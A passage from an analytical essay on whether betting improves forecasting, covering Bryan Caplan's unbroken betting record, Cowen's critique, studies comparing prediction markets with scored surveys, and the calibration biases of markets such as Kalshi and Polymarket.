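Whether money changes people's answers may depend most on who will see them. A Democrat who admits in an anonymous survey that unemployment fell under Reagan gives up only the satisfaction of siding with their party. A pundit who makes a similar admission in public may lose followers, so a payment that changes the Democrat's answer might not change the pundit's. Accepting a public bet can also be a way to show support for one's side, as it was for Srinivasan. Researchers could measure the effect of an audience by offering everyone the same bet and telling a random half that their choices will appear online under their names.

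## Whether betting improves calibration

A pundit can sincerely believe every forecast he makes and still be wrong much more often than he expects. Caplan thinks betting exposes such people. In June 2017 he reported on Econlib that he had won 14 out of 14 public bets. He agreed that one win might be luck, but wrote that someone with a record like his "almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment".

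### Caplan's record

By January 2020, Bryan Caplan's betting record on Econlib was 20 wins out of 20. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, credits him with 24 wins in a row by early 2023. In March 2024, Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) reported that he had never lost a bet.

Two of his open bets will probably end the run. One is with Bauman on global temperature, which he expected to lose from the start. The other, which is more embarrassing for him, is about AI. In late 2022 ChatGPT earned a D on his labour economics midterm. Caplan believed that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what is promised, so he bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, that AI would not get A's on five of his six latest midterms by January 2029. Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and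 Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, and he cut his estimated chance of winning the bet to 10–15%. He first thought the model had seen the answers in training, but it then scored 74 out of 90 on a new exam, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. AI models have improved so much since then that he will almost certainly lose.

### What an unbroken run shows

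Someone who picks sides by flipping a coin has a 1 in 16,384 chance of winning 14 bets in a row. This comparison makes Caplan's record look more impressive than it is, because he can turn bets down. The table shows how likely an unbroken run of wins is for people who win different shares of the bets they choose to make.

| Chance of winning each bet | 14 wins out of 14 | 24 wins out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
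| 50% | 0.006% | 0.000006% |
| 70% | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 23% | 8% |
| 95% | 49% | 29% |

Even someone with an 80% chance of winning each bet would rarely win 24 in a row, so Caplan's true rate is probably higher. But the table's figures hold only if the bets are independent. A list of his bets on Econlib (2016) includes one that unemployment would fall below 8% by June 2015 and another that inflation would not reach 10% by January 2016. Both depended on the American economy returning to normal after the 2008 financial crisis, so a different recovery might have lost him several bets at once.

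Caplan also chooses his opponents well. One bet him $50 at even odds that Ted Cruz would win the 2016 Republican nomination, and a reader of Econlib (2016) asked why anyone would take even odds when a prediction market was paying 10 to 1. If the market odds were accurate, Cruz had about a 9% chance and Caplan could expect to gain $41. He didn't need special knowledge of Republican politics to win, because his opponent had ignored the market.

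Negotiating the terms also helps Caplan. One opponent had been predicting that the European Union would soon collapse, but the bet they agreed on was only whether a large country would leave before 2020. A reader of Econlib observed that striking predictions usually become more modest like this when someone has to put money on them. Britain left on 31 January 2020, a month after the deadline, so Caplan won.

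Scott Sumner wrote in the same place that he would have taken Caplan's side in most of the 20 bets settled by then, and would have expected to win about 16. He still found 20 wins extraordinary. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, attributes the record to "good judgment on what pitches to swing at". A commenter there pointed out that Caplan has never said how many bets he turned down.

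In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, Caplan rejects the suggestion that he just takes the consensus view, because he thinks the consensus on interesting questions is often "innumerate and paranoid". He adds that saying he takes the side a betting market would favour explains nothing, because often no market exists and he has to work out that side himself. That is a fair reply, and knowing which popular predictions are exaggerated is a real skill, but it is a different skill from knowing whether an event is 60% or 80% likely.

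A count of wins can also mislead when the odds vary. Someone who always risks $10 to win $90 on events with a 20% chance loses four bets out of five, yet gains an average of $10 per bet. Someone who gives 100:1 odds on events that are 98% likely wins nearly every bet but loses money in the long run. Most of Caplan's bets were at or near even odds, so his win count is less misleading than it would be for someone like Brundage.

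Small differences in skill take a long time to show up. Over 150 bets, a person who wins 80% of the time averages 120 wins, and a person who wins 70% of the time averages 105. If onlookers treat 116 wins as enough to show the higher rate, they will recognise the better bettor about four times in five and mistake the weaker bettor for the better one about 3% of the time. Telling the two apart by comparing their records takes nearly 300 bets each. Caplan settled 24 bets in about 15 years, so at that rate he would need more than 90 years to reach 150.

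### The unemployment bet

Tyler Cowen gave Caplan 10:1 odds that US unemployment would not fall below 5% within 20 years. It reached 4.9% in January 2016, with more than half of that time left. Cowen did not dispute that he had lost, but called the episode "a good example of what is wrong with betting on ideas". He argued that betting locks people into positions, makes them root for an outcome, and turns the result into a contest over status. He also thought that celebrating a win discourages reflection. In his view, Caplan was celebrating his belief that labour markets soon return to normal, even though weak wages gave him reason to question it.

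That objection has some basis, because the unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Suppose a town has 640 people working or looking for work, and 60 of them are unemployed, a rate of 9.4%. If 30 of the unemployed give up looking, the rate falls to 4.9% (30 / 610), even though nobody has found a job. A bet on the share of adults with jobs would have addressed Cowen's concern more directly.

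Caplan replied point by point on Econlib. He wrote that betting locks people in only by making them say clearly what they think, and that rooting does no harm if neither side can affect the result. He called a loss "an ironclad reason to reduce confidence" in the theory and in the judgement of the person who held it, but not proof that either was bad. As for celebration, he thought that pundits who never say what would count as defeat celebrate all the time. He accepted that there were broader questions about the labour market, but said people should learn from the narrow answer before changing the subject.

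Caplan is right that the loss counts against Cowen's forecast, and the odds determine how much. By offering 10:1, Cowen implied that the outcome had at most a 9% chance. Someone who called it a toss-up would have given it at least 5.5 times that probability. The loss is therefore stronger evidence than most single bets provide. It is evidence that Cowen was overconfident about the unemployment rate, but much weaker evidence about whether the labour market had recovered.

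Their disagreement about reflection is harder to settle, but some losers have reflected. Henderson (2022), in *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan*, conceded a bet on college enrolment before Caplan contacted him. He had expected enrolment to fall because of high debts and other ways to gain qualifications, and he recognised that if he had won, it would have been because colleges closed their classrooms in the pandemic. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu made an earlier bet on slow AI progress and came to expect to lose. One of them wrote in a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that his timelines were "simply too long" and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones. Caplan wrote after GPT-4's exam that base rates had "clearly failed" him.

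These people all lost or expected to lose, whereas Cowen complained mainly about winners. They also chose to bet and to write about it, so they may be unusually willing to admit mistakes. And no one knows how well Caplan would have forecast if he had never bet. To find out whether betting makes people more accurate, researchers have to assign some people to bet and others only to state probabilities.

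### Markets compared with asking

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues ran that comparison in "Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds" (2017). More than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events over two years. The researchers randomly assigned some to prediction markets, where they traded with play money and competed on earnings. The rest stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on their Brier scores.

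Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams beat the market when the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records, then moved the teams' average away from 50%. The last step makes sense because people often have different evidence. If ten people each say 70% for different reasons, their reasons together may justify 85%. The teams' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

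Jason Dana and colleagues made a closer comparison in "Are markets more accurate than polls?" (2019) by having the same people trade and state probabilities. Before each trade, participants rated the event's likelihood from 0 to 100. These ratings, combined with similar methods, were at least as accurate as the market prices, and ratings and prices together were more accurate than prices alone. The traders therefore had information that the prices did not fully reflect. For example, two people may each buy ten contracts at 60 cents when one thinks the event is 65% likely and the other thinks it is 95% likely, and both purchases affect the price in the same way.

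The people in Dana's study were about to trade when they stated their beliefs, which may have made them think harder. Atanasov's forecasters did well without any trades to prepare for, so preparing to trade can't explain their results. But they were scored and competed with one another, so Atanasov's study is evidence that regular scoring can replace a market, but not that casual opinions can.

Betting real money may not make forecasts much more accurate than betting play money. In "Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?" (2004), Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared a real-money market with a play-money market over one season of American football and found them equally accurate. They suggested that real money gives people more reason to look for information, while play money gives more influence to people who have forecast well before, because they have the most to bet.

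### Betting on whether studies replicate

Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) asked psychologists to bet in a market on whether 41 published results would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies, and 16 did. If a final price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success and one below as a prediction of failure, the market was right for 29 of the 41 (71%). A survey of the same people before trading was right for 58%, and predicting failure every time would have been right for 61%.

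That gap between market and survey amounts to only about half a dozen studies, and it was smaller in later projects. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, of which 13 replicated. The market was right about 18. On average, traders expected 63% to replicate when betting and 61% when surveyed. The actual rate was 62%. Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) combined four such projects, covering 103 findings. Market prices were right for 73% of them, but the prices' correlation with the results was 0.58, barely higher than the 0.56 for survey answers.

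Researchers evidently have a fair idea of which findings are unreliable, and surveying them captures most of what they know. The markets had an advantage over the surveys, because traders had days after answering the survey to watch prices and reconsider.

### Are large markets well calibrated?

Newspapers now quote prices from exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket as probabilities, which is sometimes nearly right. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, analysed 23 million trades on sports results at Kalshi and found that calibration was almost perfect in the middle of a contract's life but much worse near its end. Combined bets, which pay only if several teams all win, were too expensive at every stage, and the more teams they included, the more overpriced they were. If bets on three teams in separate games each cost 50 cents, a bet on all three should cost 12.5 cents.

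The number of trades overstates the amount of evidence, because all the trades on one game depend on the same result. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares markets by subject, time remaining and trade size, and warns that pooling them can hide large differences in calibration. In Kalshi's political markets, larger trades tended to have more compressed prices, meaning prices too close to 50 cents, so people who stake more don't always give a better estimate of the probability.

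A price is also an uncertain guide to what traders believe. Charles Manski showed this in 2006 for a market in which everyone has the same budget and spends all of it on whichever side looks profitable. At a price of 60 cents, 60% of traders must think the event is more than 60% likely. Their estimates could be anywhere from just above 60% to 100%, and the other traders' estimates anywhere from zero to 60%, so the average belief could be as low as 36% or as high as 84%. If all traders followed the Kelly rule, the price would equal their average belief weighted by wealth, but real traders don't all follow the same rule.

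Fortune reported in January 2026 that a study had found a "perfect forecast record" for Kalshi on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, ahead of professional forecasters. A perfect record doesn't establish calibration. If a market gives the most likely outcome a 70% chance before each of 20 meetings, and the favored outcome happens every time, 70% was much too low.

### Unlikely and distant events

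Many markets overprice very unlikely outcomes, a pattern known as the favourite–longshot bias. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found in 2013 that prices were reasonably calibrated for events in the near future, but long shots were too expensive and favourites too cheap when the event was far off. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) explains that the bias can change as information arrives, because it depends on how much trading reflects private information and how much is noise.

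Locked-up money partly explains why betting prices can overstate the chance of unlikely events. During 2025 people placed $3.3 million on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, and Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports the gain for those who bet against it. Earning 5.5% over a year means paying about 95 cents for a bet that pays a dollar, which leaves the other side at about 5 cents. If traders could earn 4% on government debt, even someone certain that Christ wouldn't return should have paid no more than 96 cents, so the 5-cent price doesn't mean that traders saw a 5% chance of the Second Coming.

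In general, a person who thinks an event has probability p, and can earn a return r elsewhere, will bet against it only if its price is above

1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)ᵀ

where T is the number of years until the market pays. At 4% interest, an impossible event can cost up to 4 cents if the market lasts one year, 18 cents if it lasts five and 32 cents if it lasts ten before betting against it becomes worthwhile. An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on money tied up in open contracts, as Kalshi has done.

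Fees also keep wrong prices from being corrected. If a contract costs 3 cents and the event has a 2% chance, betting against it ties up 97 cents for an average gain of 1 cent, so a 1-cent fee removes the whole profit. It is also hard to measure how wrong such prices are, because a researcher needs the results of about 1,300 separate events to tell reliably whether contracts priced at 2 cents pay out 2% or 1% of the time. For questions that take ten years to settle, nobody will have that many results for a long time.

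Someone confident enough can still profit from a slow market. In *Elong Odds*, Wilkins describes Alan Cole, a tax economist who in 2025 bet $342,195.63, by his account his life savings, that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team would not reduce federal spending that year, and won. If more people with his knowledge had been willing to tie up their savings, he would probably have got worse odds. Under the Kelly rule, he should have staked everything only if he was certain of winning.

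Insiders usually push prices towards the truth, but they also give everyone else a reason not to bet. The problem is worse when a trader can control the result. According to Fortune headlines from June 2026, federal authorities were investigating whether George Santos, a former congressman, had illegally bet against his own actions on Kalshi, and critics accused a Spanish football club of betting $600,000 there on its own relegation. A club that loses income when it is relegated might want such a bet as insurance, but the bet also gives it less reason to win and so may change the probability that the price is supposed to measure.

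### A refused bet when a market exists

Refusing a personal bet is weaker evidence of what someone believes when a public market exists on the same question. If the market sells a contract for 40 cents and a proposer offers the same contract for 50, even someone certain that the claim is true should refuse and buy from the market. A reader of Econlib gave the example of a person who believed in September 2012 that Romney would win, and could get better than even money from a betting site. If the proposer instead asks 30 cents, anyone can accept and resell at 40, so acceptance is not evidence of belief.

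Refusing to buy on a prediction market as well is stronger evidence that someone doubts his own claim than refusing a personal bet alone. A market contract requires no negotiation with an opponent, no trust that the opponent will pay and no public embarrassment, which removes many of the sincere reasons for declining a personal bet. Someone who says a claim is 90% likely but won't anonymously pay 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it is true needs another explanation, such as a principled objection to gambling or reluctance to tie up money for years. Onlookers usually can't see whether he has bought a contract, although he can show them.

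Sumner tells people who want to bet with him to "bet with the financial markets", because his view of the future is the market's view. This is consistent, since a person who agrees with the market price expects no gain from betting on either side. It works less well when the available market covers a slightly different question. One of his readers pointed out that people who bought gold because they expected high inflation made a good investment, even though the inflation did not arrive.

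### Keeping score without an opponent

People can also get feedback by publishing probabilities and scoring them. American weather forecasters have given the public a chance of rain since 1965, and Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in 1977 that it rained about as often as the forecasters said it would. The forecasters had no money at stake, but they predicted the same kind of event every day and soon learned the result. At one forecast a day, a forecaster would make 150 in five months.

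Forecasts about AI take longer to score. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, could score only 69 of them by June 2023. That is still nearly three times as many results as Caplan collected in 15 years, and each came with a stated probability.

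Scoring has to use the probabilities that forecasters state. Walsh's *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* reviews 25 published forecasts and counts 19 as correct, four as wrong and two as undecided, for a success rate of 80% with ties counted as half. One of the forecasts counted as correct gave a 20% chance that Congress would pass a major tariff bill, which it didn't. This method gives a forecaster the same credit for saying 20% as for saying 1%.

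A forecaster can also publish their reasoning in advance. *AI forecasting two years in* reviews predictions from July 2022 about how well AI would do a year later on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test. It compares them with Metaculus forecasts from the same day, and checks the forecaster's original reasoning as well as the final numbers. This comes closer than a wager to what Cowen wanted, because a forecaster can find out that they got the right answer for a bad reason.

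When forecasts are scored without betting, nobody has a financial reason to challenge a vague or easy question. Someone who predicts every day that the sun will rise will have an almost perfect Brier score, but will struggle to find anyone to bet against them. Forecasting sites partly solve this by setting the questions themselves and comparing people who answer the same ones. But people who exaggerate their confidence on these sites still lose no money when they are wrong.
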